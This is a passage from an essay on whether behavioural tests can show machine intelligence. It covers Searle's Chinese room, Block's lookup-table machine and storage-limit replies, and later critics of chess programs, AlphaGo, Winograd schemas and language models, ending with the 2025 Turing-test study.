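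A supporter of the reply can say that there are now two systems in one head, and that the man can speak only for the one that knows English. Searle thinks this begs the question, because the only reason to credit the second system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He has a point, but his own answer has a similar weakness, because it assumes that if the man understands nothing, no process inside him can understand anything, which the supporter denies.

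According to the robot reply, a computer's symbols would be connected to the things they stand for if it controlled a robot that could see through a camera, walk about and hammer nails. Searle says this already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms and legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only following rules about shapes.

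Other researchers proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. In response, Searle replaces the room with water pipes. Each connection corresponds to a synapse, and the man follows instructions about which valves to open. The right answers come out at the far end, but Searle thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to cause understanding, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

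### Why no test result could refute the argument

The argument is meant to show that running a program is never sufficient by itself for understanding, though people often take it to show much more. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines that do. He allows that people might build a thinking machine if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He says it is an empirical question whether anything other than a brain has those powers, like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll. He also makes no prediction about what computers will fail to do.

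No test score can count against his claim, because the man in the story already gives perfect answers. A different program would not refute it either, since the man could follow that one too. The claim is conceptual, so opponents have to argue against it, as supporters of the systems reply do. Because it is compatible with every possible score, nobody can use it to predict a poor one.

Searle treats behaviour as a kind of evidence. He agrees that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that it had a mind, as long as nobody knew how it worked. He would drop that supposition if he learned that a formal program accounted for the behaviour. His position resembles that of the critics Turing complained about, who considered any method a machine might use "rather base", but Searle accepts some physical mechanisms, namely brains, and gives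 a reason for excluding programs.

Searle's account of what brains have and programs lack is much less detailed. One objection, which resembles Turing's charge of solipsism, is that we know other people's minds only through their behaviour. Searle replies that the issue is what we attribute to other people, not how we know they have it. He says we credit apes and dogs with minds because of their behaviour and because they are made of similar stuff to us, but he never says which properties of that stuff matter. Without knowing those properties, nobody could find out whether a silicon device had the right causal powers, even though he calls such questions empirical.

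In one of his replies, Searle turned the charge of shifting standards against the enthusiasts. Some of them had said that digital computers were just the current technology, and that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal processes understanding requires. Searle answered that this redefines artificial intelligence as whatever artificially produces cognition. Strong AI had been a precise thesis about programs, he argued, and once it was redefined there was "no longer a testable hypothesis" for him to object to.

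### Block's machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) attacks a different view, that intelligence is simply a capacity for certain behaviour. Block stated this view as carefully as he could for its supporters, as the claim that intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. This definition doesn't depend on a judge, who might be gullible, and it covers the remarks an interrogator could have made as well as those actually made.

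Block then describes a machine that fits the definition. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A large team writes down every such conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible. To keep that party's replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They record the whole list on tape.

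When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this for an hour, always with a sensible reply. Yet Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers.

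Ned Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He answers the objection that he has just redefined "intelligent" with the story of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. People who find this out stop treating the games as evidence of his talent. They don't think they have redefined talent, because they already accepted that a performance can be misleading.

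Block also argues that his view is not a prejudice in favour of human beings. Suppose people trade with Martians, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, and then discover that Martian minds process information quite differently from human ones. Deciding that the Martians were not intelligent after all would be chauvinism. Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing rules out intelligence. Searching a list of recorded conversations is the clear case, because the processing is so elementary. Block admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires.

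This makes Block's position easier to test than Searle's. If Searle is right, every computer program is in the same situation as the man in the room. But Block says in a footnote that he believes some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. Anyone who uses his argument against a particular machine therefore has to show that the machine works in a disqualifying way, and that claim could turn out to be false.

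### How large the table would have to be

The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls Block's argument the best one against behavioural tests, and sums it up as the worry that "maybe the exhibited behaviors were just memorized". The usual answer is that there is not enough room to memorise them.

Block himself raised the objection that his machine would have to store too many conversations to be built. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are around 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of these make sense and that an hour's test needs about a hundred sentences. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is defined as the capacity for sensible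 conversation, a single conceivable machine that has this capacity but lacks intelligence is enough to refute the definition.

This defends his conclusion about the definition well, but a person talking to an actual machine wants to know whether that machine could be working from a table. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) tries to reconcile the standard philosophical view that passing a Turing test is not sufficient for intelligence with the strong feeling that a machine which passed would deserve some credit. In an interactive proof, a questioner puts unpredictable questions to somebody who claims to know something, and becomes more certain with each right answer, though never completely certain. Shieber (2006) argues that the test can reveal the extra conditions that intelligence requires if we accept statistical proof in place of logical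 proof and make weak assumptions about what can physically exist.

The statistical part works like sampling. If a machine had sensible replies to only half of the remarks a judge might make, it would reply sensibly to twenty randomly chosen remarks in a row about once in a million attempts. A long run of sensible replies is therefore strong evidence that the machine could have handled most of the remarks the judge did not make. The physical assumptions then rule out that it had stored all those replies.

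A rough calculation shows how quickly a table runs out of space. Suppose the interrogator types 200 five-character words a minute, and each character carries one bit of information, so it doubles the number of possible remarks. Each second then adds about 17 bits and multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe could store one conversation, the table would be full after 16 seconds of typing.

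Shieber's own estimate of the limit, based on the age of the universe, is less than a minute. Even if the universe were old enough to have ten times the radius, and so a thousand times the volume, the limit would rise by only about 0.6 seconds. In *There can be no Turing-Test-passing memorizing machines*, Shieber (2014) shortens the limit further by taking communication time into account. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply stored on the far side of the galaxy would take thousands of years to arrive. A machine that answers within a few seconds can therefore use only the nearby part of its table.

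### Levesque's summation example

The computer scientist Hector Levesque uses a similar argument against Searle in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He replaces Chinese conversation with a much easier task to analyse, adding twenty ten-digit numbers. The man in this room doesn't know how to add, but he receives a list of numbers, follows the instructions in a book and hands back the correct total. Searle's answer to the systems reply assumes that the man could memorise such a book and still lack the ability, so Levesque asks what the book could contain.

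If the book were a table that listed every possible question with its answer, nobody could print it, let alone memorise it. There are 10¹⁰ ten-digit numbers if we include those that start with zeros, so there are (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ possible lists of twenty. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to hold 10¹²⁰ entries. Leaving out lists that contain the same numbers in a different order would reduce the total only to about 10¹⁸².

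A book that fits in the room would have to work differently. It could list the hundred sums of two single digits, explain how to carry a one to the next column, and tell the man to add the first two numbers, then add the third to the result, and so on. A man who memorised that book would have learned to add. Levesque concludes that even this simple behaviour is too complex for anyone to produce without the appropriate mental qualities, and that Searle's answer to the systems reply fails.

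The example shows that Searle was not entitled to assume that a man could memorise just any rule book and learn nothing from it. But Searle could accept the point about the size of the table and still object. He had already said that an adding machine can calculate without knowing that "4" means 4. Similarly, a man who has memorised the short book might know which shape to write after which without knowing that the shapes are numbers. Levesque's argument is strong if adding is just carrying out the procedure. But if adding also requires knowing what the numerals stand for, the man may be unable to add, and the dispute is again about a concept, so the size of the table is irrelevant.

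### Shortcuts that are small enough to fit

Block thought that anyone who appeals to limited resources has already conceded his point. He discusses a proposal, which he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, to define intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies while avoiding an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the resources needed. Block is right that this is a form of psychologism, because it adds a condition about what happens inside the system. But even if intelligence does not consist in behaviour, as Block holds, behaviour can still provide evidence about whether a machine meets that condition.

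The size argument works only when the questions come from a range too large to store. A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is far too few to store the answers for every possible list of twenty ten-digit numbers. If it correctly adds such lists when they are chosen at random, it cannot have looked up the answers. But a model could easily store the answers to a published benchmark of a thousand questions, so a critic who suspects contamination is suggesting something physically possible.

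Showing that a machine cannot be using a complete table of answers, because the range of questions is too large, does not establish that it uses a general procedure. Suppose a program adds two numbers column by column, but decides whether to carry by looking only at the two digits immediately to the right, ignoring anything carried into their column. It would get about 65% of random pairs of ten-digit numbers right. Given 5,555 + 4,445, it would answer 9,900 instead of 10,000, because the carry has to pass through several columns. The program is tiny, so no argument about storage could rule it out. Anyone who suspected this shortcut could expose it with a few well-chosen sums, but a high average score on random sums would not necessarily rule out subtler mistakes of the same kind.

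ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitates a psychotherapist, took about two hundred lines of code in one version. Block describes how it ranks key words, so that "My father is afraid of everybody" triggers a reply about fathers, because "father" ranks above "everybody". If it finds no key word, it may return to something the user said earlier or reply with "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?" It rarely fooled people for long once they set out to explore its limits. Block suggests that combining such tricks with a fairly small table of stored replies might do as well in a Turing test as most people, since real people get bored, misread questions and ramble. He did not build such a machine, so this is speculation, but he is right that an unintelligent machine need not be perfect to pass.

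Block also describes a machine to which the size argument does not apply. It starts with the position and velocity of every particle in your body and calculates how they will move, including how your fingers will move as you type. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so a longer conversation does not require a larger machine. Block says this machine is "arguably" unintelligent, because it is computing the paths of particles and not thinking about the question, but he admits that his case is incomplete. Many people would credit the machine with whatever the simulated person has. Longer conversations would not help settle this disagreement, since both sides expect the machine to reply exactly as you would.

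### What philosophers say about language models

Language models now hold conversations that many people cannot tell from human ones, so these arguments apply to existing machines. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, William Rapaport (2025) sets out three claims that cannot all be true: anything that passes the Turing test can think, current language models pass it, and current language models are "stochastic parrots" that do not think. "Stochastic parrots" is a well-known description of language models as systems that combine words by probability without reference to meaning. Searle and Block give reasons to reject the first claim, since both describe systems that pass the test but lack what it is supposed to detect.

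Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, holds that how a system produces its output is irrelevant to whether it passes as intelligent, because a judge responds only to the output. We don't examine people's neurons before we call them intelligent. He argues that saying a language model only predicts the next word is like saying that he is only firing neurons when he is also writing an essay. But he thinks the judge matters. A "credulous" judge has a friendly chat and accepts the system, while an "incredulous" one, usually an expert, probes for the features that intelligence requires. Rapaport lists eighteen of these features, including making plans, revising beliefs, caring about truth and acting without a prompt, and thinks current models lack many of them.

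Rapaport deserves credit for publishing the list as a set of research goals. He recalls that Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, named abilities that programs lacked and that some programs later acquired, and he concedes that models may already have some of the abilities on his own list. But several of his verdicts depend on the internal processes that he calls irrelevant. He grants that models seem to draw inferences but objects that they do not do so "on the basis of a reasoning module", and he doubts that their questions come from real curiosity. If only output matters, as he says, he should describe the mistakes that a system without a reasoning module would make, and withdraw the objection if a model stopped making them.

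Kristina Šekrst takes Searle's side in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026). One of her examples is a technique in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, which she concludes is not even a rudimentary form of self-awareness. She says that a student who learns by trial and error fits each mistake into a wider understanding of the subject, while the model only gets better at recognising patterns. Its answers may become more accurate without the model understanding any of them.

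Šekrst accepts that human thinking is opaque too, but says that introspection and behaviour support the belief that people understand. If behaviour is evidence of understanding in people, she needs a reason to give it so little weight in models. Her reason is that models "rely solely on statistical correlations". This is a hypothesis about mechanism, and studies of a model's internal workings could count against it. Such evidence would not affect Searle's argument, which applies to every program, statistical or not. His argument also rules out the possibility she leaves open when she says that AI lacks understanding "at least in its current form", since a better program would still be a program. Šekrst can defend either position, but only the one about statistical correlations gives her a reason to change her mind about a future model.

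## Tests that were passed, and what critics said afterwards

Unlike Searle and Block, who wrote about imaginary machines, other critics wrote about real ones. Some of them predicted that machines would fail at a task before anyone had built a machine that could do it, so what they said before a test can be compared with what they said afterwards.

### Dreyfus and the early chess programs

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared this prediction with the programs that existed and reported that none could play "even amateur chess". In 1959 another philosopher had told a symposium that machines were capable of "a good game". The next year, the program Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw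 lost to a ten-year-old novice.

That was a fair correction of exaggerated claims, but Dreyfus also argued that digital computers would make little further progress. A chess program cannot follow up every possible move, so it has to judge which positions are worth exploring, for instance by checking whether a piece is in danger. Whether a piece is in danger depends on which pieces defend it, the stage of the game and who has the initiative, and some of these factors depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus argued that a program that left these factors out would play crudely, and one that included them all would get stuck in a loop. Human players define "danger" only as precisely as the situation requires, which he thought no digital computer could do. He concluded that significant progress at games like chess and go would need an entirely different sort of computer.

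In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert (1968) describes arranging the game and says a newsletter printed it next to Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess. Dreyfus complained that the remark was a statement of fact, not a prediction. He was right, but he had made predictions elsewhere in the report, and Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as a significant development.

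Papert described the shift from what the program did to how it did it before Dreyfus made that shift. He argued that if Dreyfus denied having been wrong about chess, because the program was not world champion and did not "think" like a human, then Dreyfus had given no reason to doubt that machines could reach ordinary human ability and should not have accused researchers of self-delusion. If Dreyfus admitted he had been wrong, then the method that had misled him about chess might also mislead him about translation or vision.

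Papert also objected that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus thought checkers could be programmed and chess could not, but the games differ only in degree. A chess position offers around 30 legal moves and a checkers position around 7, so looking six moves ahead produces 30⁶ (729 million) sequences in chess and 7⁶ (about 118,000) in checkers. Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a million times the capacity might do. According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, Deep Blue could analyse 200 million possible moves a second, and at that speed 729 million would take less than four seconds. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, Chabris reports in *Brave New Chess World*.

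Deep Blue was a digital computer, so Dreyfus was wrong about what progress at chess would require. His argument failed because Deep Blue could search so many positions that it did not need to judge each one perfectly. Dreyfus had some evidence of this in 1965, when he noted that programs without human-like rules of thumb had done at least as well as those with them wherever anyone had compared the two.

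Dreyfus also claimed that people play chess by noticing a promising area of the board before they calculate. The match did not test this claim. He published it three decades before Deep Blue, so it wasn't an excuse invented after the result, but it doesn't make his prediction correct.

Simon's prediction was also wrong, by thirty years. In February 1996, after Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue, Simon said that he had not foreseen that brute force would bring computers level with people. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times article republished in The Spokesman-Review, reports that he still called what the machine did thinking, because it recognised and discarded useless moves. By his standard, however, any computer that searches selectively thinks to some degree, including the program that lost to the ten-year-old, so winning at chess is hardly relevant to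 whether a machine thinks.

### Hofstadter and others on Deep Blue

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and might turn down a game by saying, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not hold a conversation. Ernest Davis points out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it could not even answer the question "What is checkmate?"

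In 1996, Hofstadter told the New York Times, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, since one can bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". He now placed music and literature above chess because of their emotional depth, and said it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer created them at an artistic level.

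Hofstadter's change of standard does well on the four questions, though it could look like a typical case of moving the goalposts. He admitted that his earlier view was wrong, and the design of Deep Blue gave him independent evidence that a machine could win in a way people can't. His new standard also predated Deep Blue, since the same list of guesses in his 1979 book said that programs would not write beautiful music until they had emotions as complex as ours.

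It is also reasonable to treat Kasparov differently from a chess computer. No human can examine millions of positions a second, so a person who plays at that level must be using another method. Chess can therefore be a good test of thought in people even if it is a poor one in machines. The new standard could also fail. Hofstadter said in a 2023 interview that recent language models had made some of his core beliefs collapse, which suggests that those beliefs were falsifiable.

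Davis's own verdict is harder to defend. He wrote after the 1996 match that the result disproved Hofstadter's guess about chess programs but proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won by stepping outside the game and working out where the machine was weak. He added that the essential point would remain even if the next program overcame this ability. Kasparov lost the following year, and if his win supports the claim, his loss should count against it at least a little.

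After the 1997 match, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, noticed "a lot of people rushing to assure us" that the machine was not intelligent. He admitted that he had told his own students it would be many years before a computer could challenge the best players. He used the comparison with flight to reach the opposite conclusion from Hofstadter's, arguing that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Both men accepted the same facts about the machine but disagreed about whether "thinking" names a result, like "flying", or a method, like "flapping".

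Some denials of Deep Blue's intelligence came from the machine's own side. A list of questions and answers about it, quoted in the mailing-list post *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, called it less intelligent "than the stupidest person" and said that it merely reacts. Kasparov, however, read too much into one of its moves. Distillations reports that he was unsettled by an odd sacrifice that looked human to him. One of the engineers later explained that the program had failed to work out the best move and had produced one at random. Knowing how the program chose the move showed that the move was not evidence of ingenuity.

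### AlphaGo

The 1996 article also quotes Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, who asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be now that computers were mastering chess, and suggested go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the go champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

Krašovec treats the reaction as a clear case of the AI effect. Before the match, he says, people thought go needed something like artistic intuition, and computer scientists thought a victory was at least a decade away. Afterwards, the writer James Bridle grouped go with chess as a narrow puzzle and contrasted both with imagination and creativity. Krašovec shows that the reputation of go changed, but he cites different people from before and after the match, and his examples don't show that Bridle ever thought go required creativity.

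The later critics also made quite different objections. Meredith Broussard wrote that AlphaGo is not intelligent because "It has no consciousness", a conceptual thesis that no game of go could refute. Kate Crawford explained its surprising moves as statistical analysis of millions of games. This is broadly accurate, but Krašovec reasonably asks why such a process cannot be intelligence, when one could equally describe Lee Sedol's play as the firing of neurons. Crawford still needs to argue that a statistical process is the wrong sort for intelligence.

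The most useful objection came from Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, who argued that go, unlike life, has fixed rules and a closed environment. This implies that similar methods should do worse where the rules are unclear, which researchers can check. Later evidence suggests that even in go, winning did not require everything people had assumed. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a program stronger than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against one strong version, mainly by luring KataGo into misjudging large encircled groups of stones, even though amateurs could beat it. This result gives critics independent evidence of a gap in KataGo's grasp of the game, but the evidence is only about KataGo and does not establish that go is "just" a puzzle.

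### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Davis later helped to develop a test meant to be harder to pass without thinking. Hector Levesque proposed it in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2011) and named it after Terry Winograd, a computer scientist who published the first example in 1972. One question gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and asks what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" changes it to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know something about objects and containers.

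The designers tried to exclude questions that word associations could answer. They rejected a sentence about a racecar zooming past a school bus "because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Levesque wrote in 2011 that access to a large body of English text might not help much with the test, and that anything that answered correctly would very probably be doing something we would say shows thinking in people. In *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014), he complained that programs often pass conversational tests with tricks, and recommended these questions because tricks would be much less useful on them.

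In a 2016 competition, the best program got 58% of the questions right, not much better than guessing. By 2019, a language model trained on a large collection of similar questions had scored just over 90% on Levesque's set. Most of its training was on a huge amount of text, which Levesque had said might not help.

Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque, wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) with Vid Kocijan, Thomas Lukasiewicz and Gary Marcus. They accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that the machines had acquired common sense in general. They said the test had not measured common sense as well as its designers had hoped.

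The designers had stated their criterion in advance, and withdrew it after a machine met it. They had some independent evidence for withdrawing it. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the larger collection of questions, found that word associations still gave away some of the original answers. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", for example, "predators" is associated with "lions" regardless of the rest of the sentence. After an automatic filter removed questions of this kind from the larger collection, the best model scored 79% on it, while people scored 94%.

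This gap was a good reason to think that the original test had overstated the models' ability. The criticism based on it was also falsifiable, and it has been getting weaker. In 2023 OpenAI reported a score of 87.5% for GPT-4 on *WinoGrande*. A critic who relied on the gap in 2019 should be less confident now, unless there is evidence that the newer models had been trained on the questions.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still uses Winograd's original example. If the police deny protesters a permit "because they feared violence", the word "they" probably means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it probably means the protesters. A French translator has to know which, because "police" is feminine in French. Bender says that surface patterns in text can approximate the right choice but that the general case requires understanding. Her claim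 is compatible with any score a machine might get, since she can attribute the right answers to approximation and the wrong ones to a lack of understanding. It would become a useful prediction if she said which sentences a machine relying on surface patterns should get wrong.

### The octopus and the parrot

Bender had been more specific in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which she wrote with Alexander Koller. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will respond to A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

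The octopus makes small talk without being detected. One day A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how well it works. Bender and Koller say the octopus could not build one, because it doesn't know what words such as "rope" and "coconut" refer to, though it might manage a vague compliment. Later a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks what to do. Bender and Koller say the octopus could not give useful advice and would fail the Turing test.

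Bender and Koller's argument combines a conceptual claim with claims about behaviour. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and what a speaker intends to communicate. A system trained only on form has no access to the speaker's intent, so they conclude that it cannot learn meaning. For the claims about behaviour, they gave the message about the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and they argued that this problem was beyond any pure language model.

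The claim about arithmetic was already false when the paper was presented in July 2020. GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in May, answered every two-digit addition problem in the company's test and about 80% of the three-digit ones after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt. It could have memorised the two-digit sums, since there are only 10,000 pairs of two-digit numbers, counting those that start with zero. Memorisation is harder to credit for the three-digit sums, because OpenAI searched the training data for those problems and found fewer than 1% of them. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that GPT-3 was making errors in calculation rather than failing to retrieve a stored answer.

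The independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that the critics did make falsifiable claims, that models quickly falsified them, and that "then the goalposts moved". He says GPT-3 could already handle the sample prompts in 2020. He also cites later systems that connected a text-trained language model to images or a robot with little or no retraining of the language model, which suggests that the model had learned something about ropes and coconuts from text alone. He points out that the bear question has no single right answer, because standard safety advice differs for the two main kinds of North American bear.

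Other people in the same discussion replied that only the claim about arithmetic had clearly failed. The octopus heard two castaways chatting, while GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the internet, including a great deal of advice about bears. A model's success with the bear prompt therefore doesn't show that the octopus would have succeeded. This is a fair reading of the story, but it makes the story less relevant to actual models, which were the subject of Bender and Koller's argument.

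Gwern also attributed the prompts to the wrong paper at first. The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which doesn't contain the octopus or the prompts. That paper is harder to refute than the 2020 paper because it says less about what models will fail to do.

Bender and Koller made the conceptual claim from the start, so Bender is not changing her standard when she repeats it. But they had also presented the failures as consequences of that claim. If systems trained on form can do the arithmetic and give sensible advice about the bear, Bender would have to revise her view and accept either that they have learned some meaning or that meaning, in her sense, matters less to these tasks than she thought.

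In 2026 Bender wrote that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are at a fundamental level "only manipulating linguistic form". She argued that readers make sense of any text by imagining a mind behind it, even when there is none. She also argued that claims about "reasoning" extrapolate from a finite set of test questions and are unsupported without a theory of how the system does better than chance. Her alternative hypothesis was that the system models the distribution of words and the testers mistake this for reasoning.

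Bender's demand for a theory is reasonable, and researchers could meet it. The alternative hypothesis is less clear, because a system might model the distribution of words in mathematical proofs by working through the proofs. She would need to name an observation that distinguishes the two.

The 2020 argument is also hard to apply to current models. Bender and Koller limited it to training on form alone, and allowed that data containing something more, even labels for how two texts are related, might teach a system some aspects of meaning. Developers now train leading models on images, on human ratings and on whether the code they write works. Bender may have good reasons for thinking that none of this makes a difference, but the octopus thought experiment does not provide one.

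### Marcus's lists of failures

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI systems need explicit symbols, gave GPT-2 the beginnings of short passages and published its continuations in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020). In one passage, there were six frogs on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2 gave the new total as 17. In another, someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, and GPT-2 placed the clothes at "my mom's house".

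GPT-3 came out later that year, and Marcus and Davis tested it with new passages in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 had the person drink it, then wrote, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw.

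Later models answer questions like these routinely. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander revisited the lists and found that newer versions of GPT-3 got most of the previously failed questions right, and he predicted that larger models would get the rest right. Marcus replied that developers might have trained on the published examples, and that fixing particular mistakes doesn't fix the underlying problem, since new mistakes are easy to find.

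Each prompt shows only what one model did on one occasion, so a later model's success does not make Marcus's report false. Dreyfus could say the same about amateur chess. But Marcus concluded from the failures that these systems in general lack a working picture of the world, and if failures counted as evidence for that conclusion, successes have to count against it. His point about training on the examples is good and easy to test, because anybody can write a new question about frogs. Current models also solve simple new questions of this kind.

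Marcus's claim that new mistakes are easy to find is true but too weak. People make mistakes too, and a critic who can search for as long as necessary will probably always find one. To make the claim informative, someone would have to choose the type of question in advance, draw a random sample and compare the error rates of models and people. Marcus has since agreed to more definite conditions in a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

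Enthusiasts can misuse lists in the same way. A collection of a model's most impressive answers shows that it can give such answers, but not how often it does. Alexander's check of the old prompts is also weak evidence of how models handle unpublished problems.

### Impossible languages

Noam Chomsky objects that language models learn too much. In a 2023 New York Times article, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that such programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility". Chomsky holds that an inborn capacity restricts the languages children can acquire. For example, grammatical rules in human languages refer to phrases, not word counts, so no language puts a verb's ending exactly four words after the verb. If a model learned such a rule as easily as a normal one, it would be a poor theory of human language, however well it wrote English.

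Experimenters can test this claim about how a system learns. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues made several altered versions of a body of English text and trained a separate small GPT-2 model on each. In some versions they shuffled the words of every sentence, and in others they reversed part of each sentence. In a third group they replaced verb endings with a special marker, placed directly after the verb in one version and four words or four tokens later in others.

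Kallini and colleagues then measured how much probability each model gave to the words that actually came next. The models did worst on randomly shuffled sentences and best on ordinary English, with the other versions in between. The models that had to count words to place the marker also learned its position less well than the model that placed it next to the verb, but this difference was much smaller. Kallini and colleagues rejected the claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily.

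Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the most important comparison was unfair because a marker next to the verb is easier to predict than one four words away, whatever one's theory of grammar. To test Chomsky's idea, the experimenters should have compared the counting rule with a rule that places the marker at a similar distance but uses phrases to find the position. This is a good objection because it identifies a confounding factor and describes an experiment that would remove it.

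Two other studies in 2025 extended the test to more languages. Xiulin Yang and colleagues trained small models on twelve languages and found that the models largely, but not perfectly, separated real languages from altered ones. They concluded that the models share some human biases in a weaker form. Imry Ziv and colleagues used a wider range of alterations and found that GPT-2 usually learned the altered language about as easily as the original. It did not consistently separate the possible languages as a group from the impossible ones.

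Chomsky's original wording was too strong, since randomly shuffled sentences are harder for the models. Random order makes the next word harder for any learner to predict, so this difficulty is weak evidence of a specifically human bias. A narrower claim, that models don't separate the two kinds of language as people do, is consistent with some test results, but other tests could still refute it. Critics who adopt this claim are making a principled change, provided they admit they have changed position.

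The comparison with people is the weakest part of the evidence on both sides. Nobody can raise a child on shuffled English, so researchers infer which languages people can't learn from the languages that exist and from experiments in which adults learn invented rules. They use a different measure for the models. The models in these studies were also small and learned from far less text than current commercial systems do, so the results may not apply to those systems.

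### The 2025 Turing test

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen used the same time limit in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then had to say which was the person. Jones and Bergen registered their plan in advance and tested two separate groups, psychology students and paid online participants.

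| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a human persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to adopt a human persona | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the persona | 21% |

The persona was a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. It made a large difference. Without it, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time. Turing's game is about imitation, and he expected machines to use tricks, which is what a critic could call the persona. In his example, the machine pauses for half a minute before answering a sum and then gets it wrong.

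Marcus responded that machines had "sort of" passed the test but that this hardly mattered, since the test measures how easily people are fooled. He had said much the same in 2014, after a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy convinced a third of the judges at a London event that it was human, so his objection was not new. Bender argues that the test requires only the ability to simulate conversation, and that this had been apparent since ELIZA in 1966.

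The results for ELIZA, which Jones and Bergen also tested, are a problem for both of them. If gullibility were the whole explanation, interrogators should have chosen ELIZA as the human about as often as GPT-4.5, but they chose it less than a third as often. Judges trying to find the human can evidently tell a crude imitation from a good one. Something about GPT-4.5's messages made the difference, although style may have contributed more than intelligence. Jones and Bergen treat the result mainly as evidence that a model can replace a person in a short conversation without anyone noticing, and they leave open what it implies about intelligence.

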